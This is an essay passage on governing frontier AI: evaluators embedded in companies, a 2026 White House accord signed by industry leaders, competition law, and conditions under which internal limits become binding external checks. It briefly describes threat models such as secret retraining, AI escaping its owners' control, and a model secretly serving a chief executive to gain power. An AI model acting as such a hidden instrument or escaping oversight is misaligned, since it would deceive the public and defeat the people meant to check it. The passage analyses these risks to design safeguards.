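1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances without checks.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, so they could also look for the secret retraining that worries Cotra.

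Sam Altman agreed the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he called the evaluators "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express article *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, and that OpenAI had already paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks.

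Evaluators inside both companies could make an agreement between them partly self-enforcing, without a court. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each promise to spend three months on safety before their next large training run. Each would gain by starting early in secret. But if evaluators reported the cheating, the other company could start too, and the cheater would gain very little.

This works only for promises that a company's rival wants it to keep, which might not include a promise not to use secret models to lobby Congress.

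Competition law makes the second step harder. Governments are suspicious of competitors who agree to hold back their products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman replied a day later that the companies needn't wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. He is right about evaluators, whom each company can invite on its own. An agreement on how fast to improve AI is a harder case, since it could protect the public from a reckless race while also shielding the companies from competition.

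In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserved the existing order would suit Anthropic very well. Amodei may still be sincere, and his proposal for evaluators would be useful even if he weren't, because they could report on Anthropic too.

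Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The companies' own staff were more receptive. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a letter, signed by 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories and endorsed by both OpenAI and Anthropic, that calls for the ability to pace frontier AI development. Those employees could pressure a company that broke its word, but only while it still needed them.

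On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team ensure the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for getting problems fixed.

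The accord is better than having no common standard. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Musk compared the arrangement to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than grading only their own. Basu notes that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

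The accord also deals mostly with AI that escapes its owners' control. It calls for controls to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended", but doesn't say whose intentions count. A model that secretly served a chief executive could meet that standard, because it would behave as he intended. An auditor who followed the text closely might check whether the company's AI could hack a power station by accident, but not whether the company's leaders were using it to gain power over everyone else.

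### When an internal limit works like an external check

A company's internal limit can become as good as an external check, but only if outsiders can verify that the company is keeping to it and the company's leaders can't remove it on their own. Many safe-deposit boxes work in a similar way. They open only with two keys, one held by the customer and one by the bank, so the bank doesn't have to rely on the customer's honesty.

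For a limit to work, outsiders must be able to see when leaders break it, and leaders must need someone else's consent to change it. If outsiders can see a promise being broken but can't prevent it, they get a warning, which may come too late. Requiring consent to change a rule does little to restrain leaders who can break it in secret.

| Limit | What outsiders can verify now | Who can remove it | What would make it binding |
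|---|---|---|---|
| Models that obey the law | Little, unless they can inspect the training | Whoever can retrain the model | An outside body has to approve any retraining |
| Anthropic's safety policy | What the reports and reviewers disclose | The chief executive and the board together | Changes need the consent of people the company can't replace |
| Evaluators inside companies | A great deal, while they have access | Each company | A law or contract prevents the company from sending them away |
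| The White House accord | Whatever the auditors may publish | Each company | A public authority chooses the auditors and can punish violations |

The holder of the second key must be independent of the holder of the first. A board committee is a weak safeguard if the chief executive picks its members, and so is a government official if the president and the company are working together.

Forethought argues that leaders have a reason to accept rules before they know who will win, and that applies here too. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to give evaluators access. They could show they mean it by signing contracts that prevent them from revoking that access.
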